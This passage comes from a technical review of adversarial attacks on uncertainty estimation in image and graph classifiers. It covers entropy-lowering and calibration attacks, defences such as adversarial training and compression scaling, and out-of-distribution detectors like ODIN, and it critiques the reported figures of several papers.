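Each test set was half clean and half attacked images. The score is the average accuracy as the detector rejects from 0 to 99% of the images, highest total entropy first. If the network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and the worst possible detector scores 12.5%. PGD+ takes 40 steps to reduce accuracy and then 40 to lower entropy.

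| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | – | – | – |
| Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational, weight-based | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| Variational, function-based | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

FGSM did not lower entropy below that of clean images, so rejecting uncertain images raised accuracy. Ordinary PGD had no entropy term in its objective, yet it lowered total entropy so much that the dropout and variational detectors rejected mostly clean images. This matches the CIFAR results for single networks. Averaging several networks does not change the two-class rule, because total entropy depends only on the averaged probabilities.

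HMC on MNIST scored above 60% even under PGD+, so Feng and colleagues' conclusion that detection failed for all four methods is too strong. This advantage over random rejection did not carry over to FashionMNIST, where HMC scored 47.7% under PGD and 41.3% under PGD+. Their HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and they leave open how robust larger networks would be.

### When total entropy beats disagreement

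Disagreement also did less well than many researchers expected at detecting unfamiliar images. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) compared many uncertainty measures, using ensembles of ten networks and 16 pairings of a familiar dataset with an unfamiliar one. Total entropy was among the best measures overall, and a measure of disagreement came first in only one pairing. Disagreement was better at detecting moderate corruption of CIFAR-10 images, such as added noise or blur, but this advantage disappeared for the most severe corruption.

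These results seem to conflict with those of Smith and Gal, who found only disagreement useful. Apart from the coding errors, the two studies addressed different questions. An attack that drives the network into a confident error lowers total entropy, whereas an ordinary unfamiliar image is not optimized to do so.

The clean images may also have differed, since Smith and Gal thought many of theirs were ambiguous. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest their datasets contained little noise, in which case total entropy would wrongly flag fewer clean images.

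Schweighofer and colleagues also ran FGSM and PGD, but they attacked one specific network and did so only to study how the measures behave. The choice of target can change whether an attack raises or lowers entropy. Suppose ten networks each give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.95, and an attack on one of them lowers its probability to 0.01 without affecting the others. The attacked network's entropy falls from 0.199 to 0.056 nats, but the ensemble's total entropy rises from 0.199 to 0.412 nats and its disagreement rises from zero to 0.228 nats.

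Either measure would detect this attack. In practice, a perturbation that fools one network often fools others, so the rise would be smaller. An attacker who knows about the ensemble can also target all ten networks at once.

### Two studies in which uncertainty rose

*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* reports that uncertainty grew under attack, but it measured variance across dropout passes instead of entropy. Smith and Gal show that the variance of the class probabilities is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of the disagreement between passes. Variance can therefore serve as a proxy for disagreement, but not for total entropy.

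The study used a simulated dataset with four classes of ordnance and ran 100 passes per image. It gives attack results for a single image of a grenade, which had a variance of 0.222 before the attack. FGSM raised this to between 0.278 and 0.555, depending on the budget. PGD raised it to 2.454 at a budget of 0.02 and 5.614 at 0.03.

The PGD figures are too large to be variances of probabilities. The variance of one probability cannot exceed 0.25, and the variances of four class probabilities cannot sum to more than 0.75. The figures may be variances of logits, and logit variance can rise while entropy falls. If the logit margin in favour of a wrong class averages 20 across the passes, with a variance of 5.6, that class has a probability above 0.999 in nearly every pass.

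Detecting the FGSM images by their variance would also be hard. One noisy training image that the network classified correctly had a variance of 0.839, so any threshold low enough to catch the FGSM images would flag that image too. The attacks aimed only to change the label, and the researchers acknowledge that other attacks might not raise the variance in the same way.

*AEGIS*, from June 2026, uses a much larger sample, with 10,000 clean images and 10,000 for each of five types of attack. It makes ten altered copies of each image and computes five features, such as how often the predicted class changes, from an image classifier's responses. An evidential classifier then uses these features to decide whether the image is clean and, if not, which type of attack it contains.

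An evidential classifier outputs an amount of evidence e_k for each category, which can be zero but not negative. As in the Dirichlet reading of CLIP, these amounts determine the probabilities:

p_k = (e_k + 1) / Σ_j (e_j + 1)

With no evidence, all six categories are equally probable and the entropy is log 6, or 1.79 nats. If all the evidence supports one category, the entropy falls to 1.12 nats with 10 units of evidence and 0.23 nats with 120.

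| Input | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.23 |
| FGSM | 1.12 |
| Adversarial patch | 1.33 |
| Geometric change | 1.38 |
| Functional change (such as texture) | 1.41 |
| PGD | 1.45 |

These figures measure uncertainty about the type of attack, not about what the image shows. The image classifier could assign nearly all its probability to "dog" for an attacked image of a cat, while the evidential classifier divides its probability between FGSM and PGD. The results therefore do not contradict the finding that strong attacks lower an image classifier's entropy.

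Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. With six categories, an average entropy of 1.45 nats implies an average confidence of at most 0.53. The paper reports 93% accuracy on PGD images, so confidence and accuracy differ by at least 40 percentage points. The calibration error cannot be smaller than this gap, yet the paper reports 6.1%. The accuracy figure may count any attack label as correct. It is also unclear how the evidential classifier learned to recognise five types of attack, since the paper states that it was trained only on clean images.

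AEGIS performed fairly well against attacks built on other networks, with AUROCs of 88 to 91% and average entropies of 1.19 to 1.43. But the paper reports no attack aimed at the evidential classifier's entropy or at the five features. An obvious test would be an attack like the one against the CIFAR-10 consistency score.

### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales used a similar Dirichlet output but trained the network to be uncertain about specific inputs. Their Prior Network learned to give a concentrated distribution for CIFAR-10 images and a flat one for CIFAR-100 images, which served as examples of unfamiliar inputs. A second version also learned to give a flat distribution for images perturbed with FGSM.

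An attack counted as successful only if it changed the label and escaped detection. The detection threshold was set so that the share of clean images rejected equalled the share of attacks that succeeded. BIM and MIM succeeded more than 90% of the time against both an ordinary network and one using dropout. The highest success rate was 80% against the first Prior Network and 15% against the second.

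These attacks did not take the detector into account, so Malinin and Gales also designed one that did. It is designed to swap the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up. For example, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) becomes (0.09, 0.90, 0.01), which changes the label but leaves the entropy unchanged at 0.358 nats. The attack almost always reached the target class against an ordinary network.

For Prior Networks, the attack swaps the Dirichlet parameters, which preserves disagreement as well as entropy. It reached the target class in 45% of cases for the first version and 40% for the second, after many more steps. The AUROC fell by about ten percentage points.

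Malinin and Gales conclude that with appropriate uncertainty measures, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern". Their evidence does not fully support this, because the attack still changed many labels and they tried only one design. Feng and colleagues cite later work by Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) that made Dirichlet-based models fail to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Raising and lowering a Bayesian network's entropy

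*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (June 2025) tested attacks on predictive entropy using a small Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Without an attack, the network had low entropy on the digits and higher entropy on notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. The researchers tried to raise the entropy on the digits and lower it on the letters.

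One attack pushed the averaged prediction towards a chosen target. For digits, the target gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. The gradient of this objective is a product of two averages over the sampled weights, so the attack estimated each from a separate sample to avoid bias. A second attack minimised the KL divergence between a target distribution and the network's prediction. Its target was uniform for digits and put all the probability on one class for letters.

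At an L2 budget of 0.5, the first attack nearly erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters. This budget is small, allowing an average change of at most 0.018 per pixel across a 28 by 28 image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network was very small, so the result does not show how large a budget the attack would need against a larger network.

Raising entropy was easier than lowering it for both attacks. This may be because the attacker can raise total entropy either by making the individual sampled networks uncertain or by making them disagree, but can lower it close to zero only by making nearly all of them confident in the same class.

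Feng and colleagues obtained a similar result by lowering entropy alone. They used PGD to make clothing images from FashionMNIST look familiar to networks trained on MNIST digits, and scored the networks as before by rejecting the images with the highest entropy. For dropout and the two variational methods, the score fell from about 84% to 15–20%, close to the worst possible value. For HMC it fell to 47%, slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

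## Attacks aimed at the entropy itself, and adversarially trained models

An attacker can change a classifier's predictive entropy without changing the predicted class. With two classes, the attacker can raise entropy by moving an input towards the decision boundary without crossing it, or lower entropy by moving the input away from it.

### Making right answers look doubtful and wrong ones certain

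*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) attacks selective prediction, in which a classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks had an error rate of about 5% on all images, but only about 0.5% on the 80% where it was most confident.

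Their attack takes a single step along the sign of the confidence gradient. The step lowers confidence if the prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves it and tries again, up to 15 times, so accuracy stays the same. The attacker has to know the correct labels or have another accurate model to estimate them.

The table gives the selective risk on ImageNet, averaged over all coverage levels. The attacker had no access to the target's parameters and computed the perturbations on other networks. Step sizes are on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

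| Target | Overall error rate | No attack | Step 0.0005 | Step 0.005 | Step 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout entropy | 28.2% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Five ResNet50s, attack built on other designs | 22.4% | 6.4% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
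| Five ResNet50s, attack built on ResNet50s | 22.4% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 38.1% |

Answering a random subset of images would give an average selective risk equal to the overall error rate, which was 24.0% for ResNet50. At a step of 0.005, ranking images by ResNet50's confidence already gave a much higher risk of 43.7%. The worst possible ranking, with every wrong prediction ahead of every correct one, would give 58%. The attack probably affected ResNet50 most because the attacker built the perturbations on ten other ResNet50s.

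A step of 0.005 is about 1.3 levels on the usual 0 to 255 colour scale, so these perturbations are very small. The smallest step, 0.0005, is about an eighth of a level, and saving the image in an 8-bit format would erase it.

An attacker with full access did even more damage. With a step of 0.005, almost all of the most confident 20% of EfficientNet's predictions were wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to determine which inputs to reject. Its error rate on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted rose from 0.12% to 7.5% when they attacked that output, and to 8.0% when they attacked the softmax confidence instead.

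The "dropout entropy" row uses the predictive entropy of 30 dropout passes as the uncertainty score. This score was somewhat harder to disrupt than ordinary confidence, but at the largest step size it was still barely better than random. An attacker with full access did more harm by attacking the confidence of one pass without dropout than by attacking the predictive entropy itself, except at small step sizes. A defender therefore gains little by keeping the choice of uncertainty score secret.

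### Lowering entropy without crossing the boundary

An attacker who only wants low entropy does not need to know the correct label. Ledda and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to lower the uncertainty of dropout networks and ensembles on CIFAR-10. Their "stabilising attack" raises the probability of the class the network already favours, and it lowered entropy the most. A second attack minimised the variance across the sampled networks, and a third raised the probability of the most likely wrong class.

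The third attack first raised uncertainty and then lowered it, as the two-class rule predicts for an input that must cross the decision boundary. The stabilising attack moves the input away from the boundary, so entropy falls throughout and accuracy does not drop. At a budget of 8/255, the two attacks sometimes reached similar levels of uncertainty.

The attacks reduced the variance of five-network ensembles to about one millionth, compared with about one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust method they tested. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient, but they compared them with a single network and measured how well confidence ranked the predictions. They also used one step per attack, whereas the 2023 experiments used 150, and a defence that withstands a single step may fail against a longer search.

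### Four attacks on calibration

*Calibration Attacks* tests four objectives, all of which keep the predicted label fixed:

- Under-confidence: narrow the gap between the top two probabilities.
- Over-confidence: raise the top probability.
- Maximum miscalibration: lower confidence in correct predictions and raise it in wrong ones.
- Random confidence: move each prediction towards a randomly chosen confidence.

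The main experiments used a version of Square, a black-box attack. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy and a vision transformer (ViT) with 93.5%.

| Attack | ResNet-50 calibration error | ResNet-50 average confidence | ViT calibration error | ViT average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 91.6% | 6.4% | 88.2% |
| Under-confidence | 54.0% | 46.5% | 57.2% | 40.4% |
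| Over-confidence | 12.4% | 99.6% | 4.3% | 97.4% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6% | 50.2% | 61.6% | 43.1% |
| Random confidence | 55.8% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 47.1% |

The paper reports confidence rather than entropy, but these averages are extreme enough to show whether entropy rose or fell. With 100 classes, an average confidence of 91.6% means ResNet-50's average entropy was between 0.09 and 0.67 nats before the attack. The under-confidence attack raised it to at least 0.77 nats, and the over-confidence attack lowered it to at most 0.05 nats. Entropy can therefore rise or fall for the same network, images and labels, depending only on the attacker's objective.

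The over-confidence attack did much less harm to calibration, and it improved the transformer's. If every prediction has a confidence of 1, the calibration error equals the error rate, which is low for an accurate network. Calibration error is therefore a poor measure of the harm this attack does. After the attack, a system that sends uncertain cases to a human would send almost none, even when the network was wrong.

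Lowering confidence also took fewer queries to the network. For ResNet-50 predictions with a confidence near 0.9, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by about 0.1 and 36.5 to raise it to about 0.99. For the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884, and confidence rose only to 0.97. This is consistent with the first-order result that a budget allows equally large entropy changes in both directions, because the two confidence changes require different changes in margin. With two classes, going from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the margin by 0.81, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by 2.40.

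Attacks that keep the label were also harder to detect. SpectralDefense, which looks for adversarial inputs in an image's frequency patterns, had an AUROC on CIFAR-100 of 1.00 against the ordinary Square attack, 0.71 against the under-confidence version and 0.52 against the over-confidence version. But its AUROC was still 0.94 against an over-confidence attack based on PGD, so detection depends on the search method as well as the objective.

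### Recalibration and other defences

*Calibration Attacks* then tests defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The networks in the table all classify CIFAR-100 images. The last two are WideResNets from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks built to resist attacks, and the others are ResNet-50s.

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
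| None | 88.1% | 5.2% | 60.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Recalibration with splines | 87.6% | 2.0% | 68.1% |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| AAA (adjusts the outputs) | 88.0% | 3.8% | 22.5% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1% | 21.8% |
| First RobustBench network | 69.0% | 13.7% | 24.8% |
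| Second RobustBench network | 62.2% | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Temperature scaling and splines improved calibration on clean images but offered no protection, which is expected because both methods are fitted to clean images. Training on the calibration attacks was a weaker defense than ordinary adversarial training, although it reduced accuracy less.

Compression scaling, a defence the paper introduces, had one of the lowest errors after the attack. It divides predictions into bins by confidence and maps each bin to a narrower range of higher confidences. This works because the attack does most of its damage by lowering confidence in correct predictions. But if the mapping keeps the bins in order, it cannot change how predictions rank by confidence. Wrong predictions that the attack has moved above correct ones would stay there, so the attack would harm selective prediction as much as it does without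 the defence.

The attack barely changed the second RobustBench network's calibration error, which was already 19.0% on clean images. The network's confidence was stable under attack, but it was a poor guide to accuracy even without the attack.

### Graph networks

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) extended these attacks to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments. The attacker adds or removes links to the target node, for instance by making transactions with other accounts. Because a link is either present or absent, a single change can flip the label.

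The under-confidence objective in *Calibration Attacks* worked poorly here because narrowing the gap between the top two classes often swapped their order. Dang and colleagues instead minimise the KL divergence between the output and a uniform distribution, which is the same as maximising predictive entropy. Their attack also gives less weight to changes that are likely to flip the label, and explores several sequences of changes at once. In a test on 100 nodes, it lowered confidence by an average of 0.36 and succeeded on every node. A simpler gradient attack with the original objective lowered confidence by 0.29 and succeeded on 76 nodes.

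They tested nine calibration methods. The table compares three of them on two citation networks: temperature scaling; CaGCN, which spreads confidence between connected nodes; and DCGC, which changes each link's weight.

| Dataset and method | Calibration error, no attack | Under-confidence attack | Over-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora: temperature scaling | 4.5% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| Cora: CaGCN | 1.9% | 10.8% | 5.3% |
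| Cora: DCGC | 4.7% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| PubMed: temperature scaling | 5.5% | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| PubMed: CaGCN | 13.0% | 15.2% | 8.8% |
| PubMed: DCGC | 5.5% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

These increases are much smaller than those for images, perhaps because the attacker can change only a few links. DCGC was the most robust, which suggests that reweighting the links limits the effect of changing them. The under-confidence attack even lowered DCGC's calibration error on Cora, presumably because the network had been overconfident.

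Dang and colleagues also present a theorem stating that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. For under-confidence, this is right. If an ideal attack lowers every confidence to 1/K without changing any label, the calibration error is accuracy − 1/K. For over-confidence, they give

((K − 2) · accuracy + 1) / K,

which does not fit the usual definition of calibration error. For a classifier with ten classes and 90% accuracy, the formula gives 82%. But if every prediction has a confidence of 1 and 90% are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is only 10%. Higher accuracy therefore makes a classifier less vulnerable to over-confidence attacks by this measure, as the transformer's results on CIFAR-100 illustrate.

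### The uncertainty span

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, replace these separate objectives with a single measure. The uncertainty span of an input is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget:

span(x) = max H(x + δ) − min H(x + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An attacker can move the entropy only within this range, so the average span over a dataset summarises how much freedom the attacker has.

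In practice, researchers have to search for both ends of the entropy range, and a weak search makes the range look narrower than it is. Ledda and colleagues search for the lower end by making the predicted class more probable, and for the upper end by pushing the output towards a uniform distribution. The lowest entropy might come from making a different class more probable, which they don't try, so their figures are lower limits on the true width of the range.

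Their theoretical argument uses two classes. Suppose that images identical to x belong to the first class with probability z. Ordinary training minimises the average loss when the network gives that class a probability α equal to z. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of whichever class is correct by an amount β, so the average loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β).

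Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1).

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, adversarial training lowers the best output from 0.9 to 0.82 and raises the clean entropy from 0.325 to 0.471 nats. In this model, adversarial training always moves the output towards an even split, so it never lowers the clean entropy.

Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training narrows the range of entropy values an attacker can reach, at both ends. The attacker can push fewer inputs to the decision boundary, where two-class entropy is highest. Adversarial training also raises the starting entropy, so the attacker has to lower it further to reach a given low value.

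The example supports them if the attacker can move the probability by 0.1 in either direction. The ordinary network's probability then ranges from 0.8 to 1, and its entropy varies by 0.50 nats. The adversarially trained network's probability ranges from 0.72 to 0.92, and its entropy varies by 0.31 nats.

But the theorem concerns clean entropy, not the span. A higher starting entropy also has more room to fall, since an entropy of 0.05 nats can fall by at most 0.05 nats. How much the span narrows depends on how far the attacker can move the output, which is an input to the theoretical model. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

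### Spans of RobustBench models

They measured the span of 15 CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255 and eight ImageNet models at 4/255, using 8,000 images from each dataset and 150 steps of PGD. The table shows a selection of the results. The signed calibration error is roughly accuracy minus confidence on clean images, so a positive value means the model is underconfident.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Signed calibration error | Average span (nats) |
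|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Addepalli 2022, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.39 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10: Cui 2023, WideResNet | 92.2% | 67.7% | 0.32 | 0.347 |
| CIFAR-10: Peng 2023, RaWideResNet | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.27 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10: Gowal 2021, large WideResNet | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.09 | 0.555 |
| CIFAR-10: Engstrom 2019, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.09 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10: Xu 2023, WideResNet | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.15 | 0.920 |
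| ImageNet: Liu 2023, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 0.16 | 1.348 |
| ImageNet: Liu 2023, Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | 0.16 | 1.797 |
| ImageNet: Salman 2020, ResNet-18 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 0.11 | 1.850 |
| ImageNet: Engstrom 2019, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 0.06 | 2.272 |

One other CIFAR-10 model had a span of only 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues mark this figure as unreliable because the model's design is known to mislead gradient attacks.

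The ImageNet spans are wider partly because the maximum entropy is higher with a thousand classes than with ten. As a share of the maximum, the spans in the table are 15 to 40% for CIFAR-10 and 20 to 33% for ImageNet.

The models with the narrowest spans already had high entropy on clean images. In one group, which includes the Cui and Peng models, clean entropies were spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1.8 nats, and attacks shifted this distribution only slightly. In another group, which includes the Gowal and Engstrom CIFAR-10 models, many clean images had entropies near 0.1 nats. When the attacker tried to raise the entropy of these models, some images stayed near 0.1 and others jumped to around 1.6.

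Accuracy under attack was less closely related to the narrowness of a model's reliable span than underconfidence on clean images was. The Addepalli model ranks 13th of the 15 on accuracy but has the narrowest reliable span, while the Xu model ranks eighth and has the widest. Across the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable results, ranking by narrowness of span has a correlation of 0.44 with ranking by accuracy under attack and about 0.84 with ranking by underconfidence on clean images.

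Given this pattern, part of the narrowing may come from flat outputs rather than resistance to the attack. Dividing the logits by a large constant also narrows the span. If an attacker can move a two-class margin anywhere between 1.2 and 3.2, the span is 0.376 nats at a temperature of 1 but only 0.063 at a temperature of 4. The inputs still rank in the same order, so a detector with a suitably adjusted threshold gains nothing. Calibrating an underconfident model would widen its span for the same reason, so a fair comparison would require calibrating the models first.

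Underconfident models are hard for an attacker to make overconfident. Even after attacks that lowered entropy, ten of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models were not overconfident on average.

### When adversarial training may not help

All 23 classifiers in this test are adversarially trained, so the results don't compare them with undefended models. The journal version (Ledda et al., *Pattern Recognition*, October 2025) adds one such comparison, in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. At a budget of 8/255, the average span was 2.64 nats for the undefended network and 0.25 nats for the adversarially trained one, with a maximum possible entropy of 3.04 nats. The two networks also have different designs, so adversarial training may not account for all of the difference.

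Galil and El-Yaniv, however, report that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. An October 2025 study of Bayesian robustness found that an adversarially trained model did worse than an undefended one under an entropy-targeted attack.

One possible explanation is that the undefended model was much more confident. With two classes, changing the margin has little effect on entropy when confidence is close to 1. If an undefended model has a confidence of 0.999 and the attacker can move its margin by 2 in either direction, the range of entropy the attacker can reach is 0.04 nats wide. If an adversarially trained model has a confidence of 0.82 and the attacker can move its margin by only 0.5 in either direction, the range is 0.22 nats wide, about five times as large. An undefended model loses this advantage once the attacker can reduce its margin to zero,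 as attacks at the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally can. Adversarial training is therefore more likely to look harmful on an easy task or with a small budget.

The disagreement could also come from how studies measure success. Selective prediction and detection depend on how inputs rank, so a narrow span helps little if the inputs to be separated already have similar entropies. Ledda and colleagues measured this by using entropy to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images of ten unseen classes. For five of six adversarially trained models, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84 without an attack and 0.64 to 0.68 after an attack lowered the entropy of the unseen-class images. For the Xu model, which had the widest span, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so the attacked unseen-class images usually had lower entropy than the CIFAR-10 images.

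The type of model may also matter. The RobustBench models are all single networks with fixed weights. A Bayesian model averages the predictions of several sampled networks, so an attacker can also raise its entropy by making those networks disagree. Adversarial training that aims only to keep the averaged prediction correct does not necessarily prevent this. Ledda and colleagues leave Bayesian models to future work because few adversarially trained ones are available.

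They also used the same norm and budgets as RobustBench's evaluation, and these models were built to resist that kind of attack. A more informative test would be to train the same network with and without adversarial training, calibrate both versions, and attack their entropy at several budgets and in more than one norm.

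## Out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than a classifier's training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Every class the network can predict is wrong for such an input, so the useful output is a warning that the input is unfamiliar. High predictive entropy often provides that warning for unaltered natural images. But an entropy threshold that keeps false alarms rare can miss most out-of-distribution images, and an attacker can remove the warning with a tiny perturbation.

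Attacks change entropy more simply on out-of-distribution inputs than on familiar ones. An attack on a photograph of a cat has to push the image across a decision boundary, so entropy can rise before it falls. If the input is a house number that belongs to none of the classifier's classes, the attacker only needs to make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. Raising only that class's logit lowers the entropy at every step.

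### The 2016 baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) is the usual point of comparison for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers and measured how well a threshold on confidence separated test images from unfamiliar ones. The last column gives the average confidence on the unfamiliar images.

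| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |

The detector worked fairly well even though the confidence values themselves were a poor guide. The MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 91% on pure noise, so its average entropy was at most 0.50 nats out of a possible 2.30. The AUROC was still 0.90 because confidence was usually higher on real digits. The CIFAR-100 network had higher confidence on noise than on photographs of scenes, so inputs that look less like the training data do not always have higher entropy.

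The method did worse when the unfamiliar data closely resembled the training data. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on weblogs, and confidence separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of only 0.61. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the predicted distribution from a uniform one, which ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. Its results were highly correlated with those for confidence.

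Recent figures are no higher, although the test images differ. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested CIFAR-10 networks and found that confidence had an AUROC of 0.890 on SVHN house numbers and 0.853 on CIFAR-100. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) found an AUROC of 0.836 for entropy on SVHN, using a small CIFAR-10 network with 84% accuracy.

### ODIN, a detector that perturbs every input

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used a perturbation to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. Their detector, ODIN, divides the logits by a large temperature, often 1,000, and moves every image one small step in the direction that raises its confidence:

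x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max)

Here p_max is the confidence at the chosen temperature. The step is like FGSM in reverse, but it doesn't require the correct label. Like the stabilising attack used by Ledda and colleagues, it is meant to lower uncertainty, but ODIN applies it to both familiar and unfamiliar images.

A first-order Taylor approximation gives the effect of the step:

log p_max(x̃) ≈ log p_max(x) + ε‖∇_x log p_max(x)‖₁

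The gain in log confidence is approximately the step size times the L1 norm of its gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this norm tends to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones with the same confidence. Suppose a familiar image and an unfamiliar one both have a confidence of 0.90, but their gradient norms are 50 and 20. A step of 0.0012 raises their confidence to about 0.956 and 0.922, so a threshold can now separate them. If the step is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

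The high temperature helps the perturbation work on confident images. With two classes, the gradient of log p_max is (1 − p_max) times the gradient of the margin, divided by T. At T = 1, the factor 1 − p_max is only 0.0001 for an image with a confidence of 0.9999, so the step barely changes log p_max, however sensitive the margin is. At T = 1,000, the factor is close to one half for almost every image, so the gain depends mainly on the margin's sensitivity. Dividing by T makes the gains tiny, but it shrinks the differences between images' scores in the same way.

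The best-known result is for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped images from TinyImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, plain confidence accepted 34.7% of the TinyImageNet images and ODIN accepted 4.3%. The improvement varied widely across the other networks and datasets in the paper.

| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | Accepted by plain confidence | Accepted by ODIN |
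|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet (28 layers), CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| Wide ResNet (40 layers), CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 49.8% | 36.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

ODIN made almost no difference in the last row, which is the hardest test because the unfamiliar images come from the same collection as the familiar ones and differ only in class.

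The way ODIN's settings were chosen may also inflate its results. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and step size for each unfamiliar dataset using 1,000 of its images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives every unfamiliar dataset its own step size, and proposes a way to choose the step size without any unfamiliar images. A deployed system would not usually know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appears to matter little, which would reduce this concern. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature generally contributes more to ODIN's performance than the perturbation does.

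ODIN's results do not carry over directly to entropy, because a high temperature makes the two scores measure different things. For large T,

p_max ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T) and H ≈ log K − Var(z)/(2T²),

where z̄ is the average logit and the variance gives every class equal weight. Confidence therefore depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average, while entropy depends on how spread out all the logits are. Take ten classes. If one logit is 10 and the rest are zero, the lead over the average is 9 and the variance is 9. If five logits are 10 and five are zero, the lead is only 5 but the variance is 25. Confidence ranks the first image as more familiar, and entropy ranks the second as more familiar.

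This difference could favour entropy. Liang and colleagues observed that the remaining logits are more spread out for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones when the top logit has the same average lead over them. A photograph of a dog, for instance, has a high logit for "cat" and a low one for "truck". This spread slightly lowers confidence, which is one reason they raise the temperature until its effect disappears. The spread also lowers high-temperature entropy, so an entropy detector would correctly count it as evidence that the image is familiar.

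### Confident predictions far from the training data

Entropy can also be very low on an unfamiliar input without any attack. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every input x, a ReLU network's confidence at αx approaches 1 as α grows, so its entropy approaches 0.

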